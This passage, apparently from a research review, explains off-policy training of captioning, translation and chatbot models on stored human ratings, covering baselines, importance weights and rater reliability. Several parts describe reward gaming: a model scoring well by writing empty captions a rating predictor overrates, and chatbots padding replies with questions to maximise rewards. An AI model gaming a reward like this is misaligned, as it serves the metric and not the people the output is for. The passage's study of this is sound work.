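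In on-policy training, $b$ only reduces noise, because the probabilities of all captions sum to one. In $F$, the sum covers only the rated captions, and their total probability changes as the model learns, so the choice of $b$ changes the goal. Sharma and colleagues set $b$ to the average rating in the dataset but don't give the value. Their counts of captions rated above 0.5 and above 0.7 imply that it lies between about 0.40 and 0.72.

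Nonsense captions therefore count as average. A model that always wrote an empty caption for the cat photograph would have an $F$ of 0 and an implied rating of 0.5, slightly better than the 0.4991 of the model that writes sentences. Only the maximum likelihood term keeps the probability of such text low.

The maximum likelihood term probably had to counteract only a weak push towards empty captions from the rating term. In a simplified model, every caption has its own adjustable score, and a higher score means a higher probability. If an empty caption has probability $p$, the rating term raises its score at a rate of $0.000875\,\alpha\,p$, and the maximum likelihood term lowers it at a rate of $p$. The score therefore rises only if $\alpha$ exceeds about 1,140. In the similar calculation for OnPG, with a predicted rating of 0.92 for the empty caption, an $\alpha$ of about 4 was enough. Real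 captions share words, and the two terms use different pictures, so these numbers only indicate the scale of the difference, but they suggest why OffPG tolerated larger values of $\alpha$ than OnPG.

*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) makes the same point about implied rewards in recommendation and search systems. It studies systems that learn from logs in which some possible actions never occur. Ordinary importance weighting without a baseline gives those actions an implied reward of 0, which may be harsh or generous depending on the reward scale. In one test, Sachdeva and colleagues shifted all rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. The same actions were still better, but the results became much worse because 0 had gone from the lowest possible reward to the highest.

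Sachdeva and colleagues also proved that the average importance weight and the probability of choosing an unlogged action add up to one. The three weights in the cat example were 0.012, 0.0015 and 0.003, and their average, 0.0055, equals the model's combined probability for the rated captions. A team training a model like OffPG already computes these weights, so it only has to average them to track how much of the model's output the ratings cover.

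### What happens when every reward is positive?

Researchers in machine translation had met a close relative of $F$ two years earlier. A commercial translation service shows each user only the system's preferred translation, because a random alternative might be worse. The log then contains one output per input, produced with a probability of 1. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, analysed training on such logs by raising

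$$V(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \delta_t\, p_\theta(y_t|x_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the logged translation of sentence $x_t$ and $\delta_t$ is its reward. This method is called deterministic propensity matching. The older captioning models also wrote their captions without any random choice, by greedy decoding or beam search. If each picture had one rated caption and $b$ were 0, OffPG would optimise exactly this quantity.

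Lawrence and colleagues proved that if all rewards are positive, $V$ is highest when the model gives every logged output a probability of 1, including the bad ones. This is because even a caption with a rating of 0.125 adds to the sum, and it adds more as it becomes more probable.

The captions of one picture can't all have a probability of 1, so when several are rated, the objective is highest when the best one has a probability of 1. But long before training reaches that point, it can push probabilities in the wrong direction. The table shows each caption's contribution to the average update in the cat example, $p_\theta(r-b)$, multiplied by 1,000.

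| Caption | Rating | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat in the grass with a dog | 0.25 | +1.000 | −1.000 | −2.200 |
| a tiger in the grass | 0.25 | +0.125 | −0.125 | −0.275 |
| cat lying on the grass | 0.75 | +0.750 | +0.250 | −0.050 |

With $b = 0$, the update pushes hardest toward the caption with the dog because the model already gives it the highest probability. With $b = 0.5$, the rewards for the two bad captions become negative, so the update pushes away from them and the theorem no longer applies. With $b = 0.8$, training discourages even the good caption.

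Subtracting the average rating therefore fixes this problem, but another remains because Sharma and colleagues used one $b$ for all pictures. If all the rated captions for a difficult picture fall below $b$, then $F$ reaches its maximum once the model stops writing them, whatever it writes instead. Lawrence and colleagues warned of this in translation, where probability taken from a bad output may go to a worse one. For example, discouraging "cat in the grass with a dog" might make "dog in the grass" more likely. People would presumably like that caption even less, since it leaves out the cat, but in $F$ the change counts as an improvement from 0.25 to $b$.

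### Two remedies from translation

The first remedy that Lawrence and colleagues analysed is to divide by the total probability of the logged outputs:

$$V_{\text{norm}}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_t \delta_t\, p_\theta(y_t|x_t)}{\sum_t p_\theta(y_t|x_t)}$$

Statisticians call this a self-normalised estimate. For the cat photograph it is 0.001875/0.0055, or 0.34, which is the average rating of the model's captions in the rare cases when it writes a rated one. Making a bad caption more probable now lowers the estimate. Adding a constant to all the ratings adds the same constant to the estimate, so $b$ no longer affects the goal.

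But Lawrence and colleagues proved that the self-normalised version is highest when at least one output with the top reward keeps some probability and every lower-rated output has none. Because the sum runs over the whole log, a caption rated 0.875 would have to fall to zero probability if a caption of another picture scored 1. The top-rated caption could have a probability of only one in a million, and what the model writes the rest of the time would add nothing to the objective. Stopping training early can keep the model from reaching this maximum. Memory is another problem with a large neural network, because the denominator covers the full log.

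The second remedy fills the gaps with a rating predictor. For one picture, with $\tilde r$ as the predicted rating, the doubly robust estimate comes to

$$V_{\text{DR}}(\theta) = \sum_c p_\theta(c|I)\,\tilde r(c|I) + \sum_{c \in R} p_\theta(c|I)\,\big(r(c|I)-\tilde r(c|I)\big)$$

The first sum uses a predicted rating for every caption the model might write. The second replaces the prediction with the human rating wherever one exists. In the usual setting, where any output could have entered the log, the estimate is correct on average if either the predictor or the recorded sampling probabilities are correct, hence the name. Taking probability away from a bad output now improves the objective only if that probability moves to outputs with a better predicted reward. In translation tests with simulated ratings, this brought larger gains than self-normalisation alone.

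For captions, the double protection mostly disappears, because almost everything the model could write lies outside $R$, where no human rating corrects the prediction. The predictor in the 2019 study scored an empty caption above 0.9. A doubly robust version of OffPG would have kept that score and could have collapsed as OnPG did. Sachdeva and colleagues saw a milder form of this weakness. The doubly robust method was among the best in their tests when the predictor was good, but became much worse as they removed information from the predictor's input.

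One way to limit the probability that a model can give to unlogged actions is to add a constant to every reward before weighting. Lowering $b$ in OffPG has the same effect because it increases the weight on rated captions relative to unrated ones. But in the cat table, training starts to encourage the dog and tiger captions if $b$ falls below 0.25. Any method that assigns one value to all unrated captions involves a trade-off between discouraging nonsense and discouraging known mistakes.

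### Good captions that the model finds unlikely

OffPG gives the most weight to captions to which the model already assigns high probability. This helps correct common mistakes but hinders learning from good captions.

Suppose the cat photograph had a fourth caption, nine words long and with a perfect rating, and the model gave each word a probability of one in ten. The whole caption would then have a probability of one in a billion, and with four captions in the list, its coefficient would be $4 \times 10^{-9} \times 0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-9}$. "Cat lying on the grass" would have a coefficient half a million times as large, despite its lower rating. OffPG can shift probability among captions that are already relatively likely under the model, but it learns almost nothing from an excellent caption that the model gives a very low probability.

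The obvious alternative is to drop the importance weights. Each rated caption then gets a push of $r - b$, however unlikely it is, and training raises the average of

$$(r-b)\,\log p_\theta(c|I)$$

over the stored captions. Good captions now learn quickly, but the bad ones cause trouble, because the logarithm has no lower limit. Take the caption with the dog, for which $r - b$ is −0.25. Its term is 1.4 when its probability is 0.004, 3.5 at one in a million and 6.9 at one in a trillion. Training can always gain more by making an already extinct caption even less likely. In OffPG, by contrast, removing this caption completely would raise $F$ by only 0.001, and the push fades as the caption becomes rare.

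*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in language models. (REINFORCE is the original policy gradient rule, from 1992.) Its method, TOPR, gives good outputs a weight of 1 and bad outputs the ordinary importance weight, capped at 1. The importance weight is the current model's probability of the output divided by that of the model that wrote it. The table shows the paper's comparison of TOPR with simpler rules.

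| Method | Weight on good outputs | Weight on bad outputs | Objective has an upper limit | Low variance | Learns good outputs fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on good outputs only | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No importance weights | 1 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full importance weights | ratio | ratio | Yes | No | No |
| Weights capped at 1 | ratio, at most 1 | ratio, at most 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
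| TOPR | 1 | ratio, at most 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OffPG belongs in the third row by its formula, but in practice it is closer to the fourth because its weights can't rise much above the number of rated captions for a picture. It avoids the high variance but still learns slowly.

The main test used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 problems. Correct solutions received a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. The team then trained the model only on these stored solutions. Without weights, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the model's answers did not state a result in the required form. PPO, a standard method that stops learning from an output once its probability has changed by more than a set amount, made little progress. Direct preference optimisation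 did better, and TOPR did best. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but ended at a clearly lower accuracy, which supports the 2019 study's claim that bad examples are valuable.

The same experiments give only limited support for preferring TOPR to OffPG's kind of weighting. With Le Roux and colleagues' default settings, full importance weights did as well as TOPR. They failed only in a harder test, with 60% wrong solutions in the data and a much looser limit on the size of each training step. In that test, 31% of the answers were unusable by the end, compared with 12% before training. The team had also sampled the solutions from the model they were about to train, so good solutions were rarely as improbable under that model as a caption from a different system can be.

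### Should the baseline be below the average?

Without importance weights, whether training improves the model depends on the baseline. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) proved this for a model that can set the probability of each output separately, in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. If the baseline is below the average reward of the stored outputs, the trained model is at least as good as the one that produced them, and it usually still produces a variety of outputs. If the baseline is at or above the average, the trained model typically produces only one output, which may not be the best.

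For example, suppose that an older model writes caption A 80% of the time and captions B and C 10% each. The captions are rated 0.75, 1 and 0 respectively, so the average rating is 0.70. With a baseline of 0, the trained model's final probabilities are proportional to frequency times rating, which gives A 86% and B 14%, for an average rating of 0.79. With a baseline of 0.70, the trained model ends up writing only A, for an average rating of 0.75. Further rounds of training on its own output couldn't bring back B, the best caption.

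Arnal and colleagues argue that a model has less to learn from another model's failures than from its own, because it might never have made them. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, give a plainer explanation of why a lower baseline helps. Lowering it by $\delta$ changes each term to

$$(r-b+\delta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta = (r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta + \delta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$$

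The added part is maximum likelihood training on all the stored outputs, good and bad, which keeps the new model close to the old one.

In practice, lowering the baseline has a modest and uneven effect. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared a lowered baseline with GRPO, which uses the group average, on seven sets of mathematics problems. In one off-policy setting, the lowered baseline averaged 48.4 and GRPO averaged 46.4. The lowered baseline scored higher on four of the sets and lower on three.

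Le Roux and colleagues found nearly the opposite for TOPR. They varied the baseline to change the weight of correct solutions in training, and accuracy was highest when these made up only 10 to 20% of the total weight. In a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, that corresponds to a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where the average reward is 0. The two results are compatible because TOPR pushes less against a bad output as that output becomes rare. Unweighted training doesn't do this, so it needs a low baseline instead.

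The weights in OffPG also act as this brake, so using the average rating as $b$ was reasonable. Without them it would have been dangerous, because a single $b$ for all pictures is too high for any picture whose captions average a rating below $b$, and unweighted training would already be past the tipping point on those pictures.

### What must a sound off-policy update contain?

Cao and colleagues require that training leave the best possible model unchanged, which gives a more general answer. An update can meet this requirement either with importance weights for complete outputs, as in OffPG, or with a drift penalty and one particular baseline.

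The drift penalty works because it changes what "best" means. For the best model under a penalty of strength $\beta$, the penalised reward

$$r(c|I) - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(c|I)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c|I)}$$

is the same for every caption. Suppose that a reference model writes two captions equally often, that their ratings are 0.75 and 0.25, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. The best model writes them with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and both penalised rewards are 0.56. If the baseline is also 0.56, every update is zero, and it doesn't matter which model supplied the captions or how often each one appears in the data.

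In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) used this idea to train language models without importance weights. They adjusted the model until $\beta$ times the logarithm of the probability ratio matched the reward minus an estimated baseline. This worked even when the model that wrote the data was 400 training steps behind the one being trained, and it beat a version of GRPO with importance weights on competition mathematics. However, they estimated the baseline from several answers to each problem, written by earlier versions of the same model. Four or five captions by other models would give a much poorer estimate.

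Leaving the best model unchanged is also a weak requirement, since it doesn't ensure that training ever reaches that model. For the design with a drift penalty, Cao and colleagues proved how close training on a limited dataset can get to it. Their guarantee requires the data to cover the outputs of every model that training might consider, which stored ratings never do. Lowering the baseline relaxes this requirement. Under some technical conditions, the lowered baseline is equivalent to a game against an opponent who picks the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. The opponent has little freedom where there are many ratings but can make the rewards very low where there are few, so the model does best to avoid outputs with few ratings. The guarantee then needs data only on the outputs of whichever good model one wants to match. The necessary shift in the baseline also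 shrinks with more data, halving when the number of inputs quadruples.

The 2019 method meets the formal condition for the design with importance weights, because its weights cover whole captions and the sampling probabilities are known exactly. The proof also exempts outputs whose reward equals the baseline, and OffPG gives all unrated captions that reward. Its rating term therefore leaves the best model unchanged, but "best" means best according to the implied ratings, under which an empty caption is as good as an average one.

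OffPG does not usefully meet the demand for coverage. The uniform part of its sampling distribution includes unrated captions, but drawing one provides no information. The baseline adds no caution either, because Sharma and colleagues set it at the average and not below. The caution comes from maximum likelihood training on human-written captions, which is similar to the added part in the formula above but imitates people instead of the older models. This training also makes the full update settle on a compromise between high ratings and human-like captions, and not on the best model for either.

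### How could one use the same ratings today?

A team with the same yes-or-no votes would now have simpler options. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs only a label of good or bad for each output, without pairs and without a rating predictor. It takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. Let $h$ be the logarithm of the current model's probability for a caption divided by the starting model's probability. In the form that *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives, training raises the average of

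$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(h-z_0)\big) & \text{for a good caption}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-h)\big) & \text{for a bad caption}\end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, $z_0$ is the reference point, based on how far the model as a whole has drifted, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the good and bad captions respectively.

KTO avoids two of the problems above. At the start of training, $h$ is 0 for every caption, so a good caption gets the same push whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion. And because $\sigma$ levels off, the penalty on bad captions is limited. With $\beta = 1$ and $z_0$ still near 0, the push on a bad caption falls to about 0.4% of its initial strength once the caption is a thousand times less likely than at the start. Unlike OffPG, however, KTO doesn't correct the most likely mistakes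 first.

The stored ratings fit this method well. A caption rated 0.75 could enter the data as six good examples and two bad ones, which preserves the volunteers' disagreement. At the start of training, the pushes from these copies cancel for a caption with a rating of

$$\frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D+\lambda_U}$$

This is the baseline $b$ in another form. The team would still have to choose the threshold, which is 0.5 with equal weights and 0.67 when bad examples count twice as much as good ones.

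The evidence for KTO comes from language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, where it matched or outperformed direct preference optimisation, even after the team removed up to 90% of the good examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that no single method of this kind is best in every setting. KTO assumes that the starting model is a sensible reference for what people expect, and like OffPG, it has no information about captions outside the data. Its reference point and levelling-off limit how far training moves the model, but neither detects nonsensical captions.

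TOPR would be harder to apply. It divides the current model's probability for a bad caption by the probability under the model that generated it, and the 2019 study did not use the older models' probabilities. One could set the denominator to 1, since greedy decoding and beam search always give the same output. But then the caption with the dog would have a weight of 0.004 and the good caption a weight of 1. The low ratings would hardly count, and the method would be close to fine-tuning on well-rated captions, which brought no clear gain in the 2019 study.

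Using the starting model's probability as the denominator would avoid this. Both captions would begin with a weight of 1, and the push on the bad one would fade as the model became less likely to produce it. However, the calculation would then treat the captions as if the starting model had written them, when they came from eleven other models. Those models shared its general design and training data, so the approximation might be good enough, but confirming that would require an experiment on the ratings.

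## Have stored ratings improved translation and dialogue systems?

Translation researchers began training on stored feedback two years before the captioning study, first with simulated ratings and then with real ones. Training on carefully collected judgements improved translation slightly, but training on star ratings from online shoppers did not. Chatbots trained on their users' reactions got friendlier replies from users, but people did not rate them as better to talk to.

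### A simulated log of translations

Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tested whether it is enough to train on a log that holds only a system's most likely translation of each sentence and one rating for it. Two systems, trained mainly on other kinds of text, translated about 122,000 German sentences from TED talks and 30,000 French sentences from news articles. The researchers had no real ratings, so they simulated them by measuring each translation's BLEU overlap with a human translation.

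| BLEU on new sentences | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Stored scores, self-normalised | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| Stored scores plus a score predictor | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| Training on the human translations themselves | +2.82 | +2.81 |

The predictor tripled the gain on TED talks even though its estimate for a single sentence was off by an average of 15 BLEU points for the talks and 11 for the news. In the captioning study, a predictor also scored the model's new outputs, which led to empty captions. The translation systems probably had less opportunity to exploit a predictor's errors, because they had only 12 or 14 adjustable weights and training compared up to 1,000 likely translations of each sentence. Such a system can reorder sensible candidates but has little room to find strange text that scores well.

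Lawrence and colleagues also tried storing randomly drawn translations, which should work better in theory because they cover more of the possible outputs. The gains were almost the same, at 2.09 points for the talks. The researchers explain that the same phrase appears in many sentences with different scores, so even a log of the most likely translations contains some variety. Captions also share phrases with one another.

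### Shoppers' stars on eBay

Real ratings from eBay were far less consistent than simulated ratings, which never vary with the rater's mood or attention. The company translated English product titles for its Spanish site, where shoppers could view the original title and give the translation one to five stars. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) had about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Two thirds of the titles had only one rating, and more than half averaged five stars.

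Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of these titles again. They barely agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.12, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. This measure counts four stars versus five as a complete disagreement, so it somewhat exaggerates their differences. But the experts' average scores also did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). One translated title for bean seeds got one star from shoppers and 4.66 from the experts. Shoppers may have judged the product, its picture or the purchase instead of the translation.

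Three other annotators reviewed 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and accepted 42.3% of them. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones. The low eBay ratings were therefore the least trustworthy, although Seo and colleagues considered low ratings valuable for captions.

The team started with a neural translation model that had not been trained on product titles, and trained it further in different ways. The table shows its BLEU score on new titles after each kind of training. "Imitation" here combines maximum likelihood training on the stored translations with a reward for producing similar ones.

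| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.38 |
| Stars as the reward | 28.19 |
| Stars shuffled at random among the titles | 28.19 |
| Stars plus a rating predictor | 28.41 |
| Imitation of all rated titles | 34.47 |
| Imitation of five-star titles only | 34.35 |
| Imitation of a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |
| Imitation of all titles that shoppers clicked | 34.39 |
| Clicked titles, with search words as the reward | 34.52 |

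Training on shoppers' real star ratings worked no better than training on shuffled ones. The rating predictor's estimates correlated at only 0.10 with the shoppers' ratings, and it overrated translations with serious faults. Training raised the predicted rating by 1.49 points from 53.93, but BLEU hardly changed. OnPG similarly raised its predicted ratings without pleasing people.

Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the failure to unreliable star ratings, and a simulation supports this explanation. When BLEU scores replaced the stars, the same off-policy method raised the result to 30.19, or to 31.11 with a predictor, while shuffled scores brought no gain. However, the simulated log contained the starting model's own translations, whereas shoppers had rated translations from eBay's production system. The starting model may have given many of the production system's translations a low probability,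 and the method, like OffPG, learns little from such outputs. Noisy ratings are still the most likely cause, but the comparison does not rule out an effect from the change of system.

### Clicks and search words

Shoppers' searches provided a more useful signal because they showed which words the shoppers would have used. When someone searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. The team stored 164,065 cases in which the shopper then clicked on a title. In one case, a shopper searched for "candado", a word for a lock, but the translated title used "cerradura".

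During training, the model sampled new translations and received a reward for words that also appeared in the query. This reward can be computed for any translation, so the team didn't need to rate each one or train a model to predict ratings. They still needed the imitation term, because without it the model would have learned to write only the query words.

Training with the search-word reward produced the best BLEU score in the study, 6.14 points above the starting model, but imitating the same titles without the reward produced a gain of 6.01 points. The reward had a clearer effect on a score for using shoppers' own words, which rose from 63.21 with imitation alone to 68.12. That score closely resembles the quantity the team trained on, and the study did not test whether shoppers found products more easily.

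Imitation was hard to beat because the starting model had much to learn from the log. The production system's translations scored 65.33 for using shoppers' words, compared with 45.96 for the starting model, so the model learned useful vocabulary even from an average stored title. By contrast, the captioning study's starting model closely resembled the models that wrote the rated captions, so it probably had little to learn from imitating the good ones.

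### Stars or pairs?

The eBay result raised the question of how to collect better ratings. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, recruited university students who knew German and English. Sixteen of them rated 800 translations of TED sentences on a five-point scale, and fourteen chose the better translation in each of 400 pairs. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

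| Ratings included | Five-point | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| All, adjusted for strict and lenient raters | 0.28 | – |
| Only the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Without the most disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) rejects the common belief that pairwise comparisons are easier to judge than five-point ratings, based on reliability scores of 0.39 for comparisons and 0.51 for ratings. But these scores cover only five of the fourteen pairwise raters and eight of the sixteen five-point raters. With all raters included, the two formats were equally reliable. A practical advantage of the five-point scale is that researchers can correct for raters who are generally harsh or generous.

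The team then trained a translation model on the ratings, both directly and through a learned predictor that could score any new translation. Direct off-policy training on the 800 rated translations raised BLEU from 27.0 to 27.5. Using a predictor raised it to 28.1 when the predictor was trained on the five-point ratings, and to 27.8 when it was trained on the pairwise choices. The predictors therefore did better than direct training, whereas in the captioning study direct training succeeded and the predictor failed. Since learned rewards worked for translation, OnPG's collapse is not evidence that they fail in general.

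However, the predictor learned from both the human ratings and 90,000 translations of other texts with automatic BLEU scores, which supplied about four fifths of its training examples. A predictor trained entirely on BLEU scores, including scores for the 800 translations, gave a similar result of 28.2. The main results don't include a run that left out all scores for those 800, so it's unclear how much the students' ratings contributed.

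The extra translations may also have protected the model from the worst errors by exposing the predictor to a wider range of text. The team also sampled mostly from the model's more likely outputs, so that the model would rarely produce text unlike the predictor's training data. OnPG's predictor, by contrast, learned only from the rated captions.

### Feedback on parts of an output

OffPG's update lowers the probability of every word in a badly rated caption, including the correct ones. *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* (Lawrence and Riezler, 2018) avoided this problem in semantic parsing, which turns an ordinary question into a formal database query. Its system answered questions about OpenStreetMap, a public map database.

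Few people can read such queries, so a program turned each one into simple statements about details such as the town and the type of place in the search, and users marked each statement right or wrong. Nine people checked 995 queries, each checked by one person, and took an average of 16.4 seconds per query.

The starting system had an F1 score of 57.45, which combines how many questions it answered correctly with how many of its answers were correct. Training it to imitate the 531 fully correct queries raised the score to 57.79, but the gain was not significant. Training it on the correct parts of all the queries raised the score to 58.44, significantly better than both other scores. The wrong parts had a reward of 0, so training ignored them instead of lowering their probability. Most of the corrected errors were wrong map labels. For instance, the starting system searched for a florist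 under a general label for retail land, while the trained system used the label for florists.

The gain was small, but the log was also small. With simulated feedback on 22,765 queries, the same method reached 64.41, compared with 63.22 for imitation. The simulated feedback also contained no mistakes, so the larger gain does not come from the amount of data alone.

A more recent Google study, *Learning from others' mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024), is the closest parallel to the captioning work because it also reused human evaluations of older systems. Professional translators had marked the errors in translations submitted to an annual competition, and the researchers trained on about 28,000 of these translations from English to German and 31,000 from Chinese to English. Their method teaches the model to imitate the text before the first error, makes each marked error less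 likely, and ignores correct text after an error.

The table adds these parts one at a time. It shows scores on MetricX, an automatic measure on which lower is better.

| Training | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| Imitation of everything | 3.57 | 4.25 |
| Imitation of unmarked words only | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Also making marked errors less likely | 3.33 | 4.09 |
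| Also ignoring correct text after an error | 2.94 | 4.09 |

The fourth row differs from the third only in penalizing known errors, a comparison the captioning study lacks. The penalty brought a significant improvement in German but no clear one in English. This supports the claim that negative examples can help, though the effect is modest. Leaving out the text after an error helped German more than the penalty did.

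Direct preference optimisation, which used the same markings only to rank whole translations, scored 3.79 for German, worse than plain imitation, so knowing where the errors were apparently mattered. MetricX was trained on the same competition data and might favour a model trained on it. COMET, which was not trained on that data, also rated the full method above plain imitation in both languages. No people judged the new translations.

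### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

Conversation is harder to rate because many different replies can be good. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots online and stored 14,232 exchanges between the bots and users. The team calculated rewards from positive feeling in the user's reply, laughter (counted as occurrences of "ha"), conversation length, similarity between the two speakers' messages, and questions from the bot.

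The team trained new chatbots on this log without collecting more conversations. Their method estimates the future reward of each possible next word. These estimates are often far too high for words that rarely appear in the log, so the team calculated several for each word and used the lowest. They also added a penalty for diverging from the starting model.

Ninety paid workers then talked to the new bots and rated them on five seven-point scales, for a possible total of 5 to 35. The best bot trained with a drift penalty scored 14.67, while the bot given basic training without the penalty scored 11.91. The bot without the penalty had learned to ask a question in every turn and make each reply as long as possible, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?"

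These results compare ways of training on the log. Jaques and colleagues report in a footnote that the trained bots drew more positive reactions than the starting model but did not receive better quality ratings.

The follow-up study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), had a worse result, despite using 45,179 exchanges, over three times as many as before. The best bot trained on the combined rewards scored 12.18, below the starting model's 16.03. The largest drop was in the variety of the conversation. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, with so little data, the bots settled on a narrow range of replies that had earned high rewards. They also doubt that their rewards cover everything that makes a good conversation.

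Both studies also trained bots on users' explicit votes for or against a reply. In the first study, the bot trained on votes scored 13.00 and the one trained on positive feeling scored 15.40. The study concluded that reactions were the better signal because few users voted. In the second study, the scores were almost equal, at 14.53 for votes and 14.40 for positive feeling. A bot trained only to avoid repetition did best, with 15.48, but was no improvement on the starting model.

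Users' reactions can help train dialogue systems if researchers choose carefully which ones to use. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) trained new models on stored conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot, and human raters found the new models' replies better than the original's. But training for longer conversations also made replies more controversial or unfriendly, while training for positive reactions could make such replies less common.

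### Why some of these attempts worked

Individual ratings can be quite unreliable if enough people rate each output. If one person's ratings have reliability $\alpha$ and raters make independent errors, the average of $k$ ratings has a reliability of about

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

With the students' alpha of 0.23, averaging two raters gives a reliability of 0.37, and averaging ten gives 0.75. Most eBay titles had one rating, whereas each caption in the 2019 study had eight to ten votes. The formula may also explain why removing inconsistent students did not improve the translation model, which stayed at 28.1 BLEU. If every student rated every translation, the average of all sixteen already had a reliability of about 0.86, and keeping only the best eight raised it to just 0.89.

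Adding more raters does not correct an error that they all share. If shoppers rate the product instead of the translation, collecting a hundred ratings will only make the product's rating more reliable. In semantic parsing, one user per query was enough because each statement had a right answer that the user could check.

Even perfect ratings help little if they cover too few outputs. In the students' study, direct training on 800 translations reached 27.5 BLEU whether the ratings came from humans or from a noise-free simulation, so the small number of translations must have limited that method more than the noise did. A model that predicts ratings can extend a few ratings to many outputs, but only where its predictions are accurate. The chatbot logs were larger, but they had to cover open conversation, where a useful reply depends on everything said before.

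The starting model's strength determines which part of the log is useful. A weak model can improve a lot by copying a better system's outputs, even without ratings, as on eBay. A model as good as those that produced the log has little to copy and must learn from the differences between good and bad outputs, which requires trustworthy ratings. The captioning study started with a model of this second kind, but its conditions for learning directly from stored ratings were unusually good because it had many short captions, with several votes each, from models much like its own.

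## Whose judgement does a caption rating stand for?

Levinboim and colleagues collected the ratings in the 2019 study from volunteers who could see the picture. Many captions are for people who can't, and the researchers had in mind blind people, users with slow connections and people listening to a voice assistant. Sighted and blind people who rate the same descriptions agree only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.5 in the best comparison. A model trained on sighted people's ratings can therefore become more useful to blind readers, but by less than the ratings suggest.

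### Correct captions that don't help

Levinboim and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a hockey player. "Person in a sport event" is correct but leaves out the sport and the goal the player has just scored. "Ice hockey player celebrates his goal against sports team" includes both. A third caption, "A view of the game from my living room", may be true but describes the position of the camera more than the game. They acknowledge that all three captions might get similar scores on their yes-or-no question.

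A volunteer looking at an image of a hockey player can see which sport it is and may not notice that the caption omits it. Someone who has only the caption could just as easily imagine a swimmer.

Levinboim and colleagues accepted this weakness to cover more images. Asking separately about correctness, usefulness and language requires trained raters, which makes an evaluation slow and expensive, and it is unclear how to combine the answers into one score. Unpaid volunteers may also lack the background to answer such questions. By asking one simple question, the team collected votes on many more images, which helps a rating predictor generalize to new ones.

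When the team tested its rating predictor as a filter, trained raters judged correctness and helpfulness separately. (They also judged fluency, but nearly all the captions were fluent.) The predictor did well, but the published result combines the two judgements. If most of the rejected captions contained mistakes, a predictor that recognised only mistakes would also have done well, so the result doesn't show how much the votes reveal about helpfulness alone.

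### Readers who cannot check the picture

Sighted raters can see at once that a caption is wrong. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016) studied what happens when readers can't. Six blind Twitter users went through 14 tweets whose pictures had machine-written captions. Four captions were completely wrong and four more left out important information. The researchers warned the participants about errors, and captions included disclaimers such as "I'm not really confident".

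The participants mostly believed the captions anyway. When a caption didn't fit its tweet, they tended to invent a connection. For example, Hillary Clinton had tweeted a picture of herself walking onto a stage, with a message rejecting the idea that our best days are behind us, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick. One woman suggested that the skateboarder might be an older man, which would suit the message, and said she would probably have shared the tweet as a picture of a skateboarder. Another tweet asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people and showed two statues of David, which the caption described as a person with a tennis racquet. A participant guessed that the tweet was about a gay tennis player.

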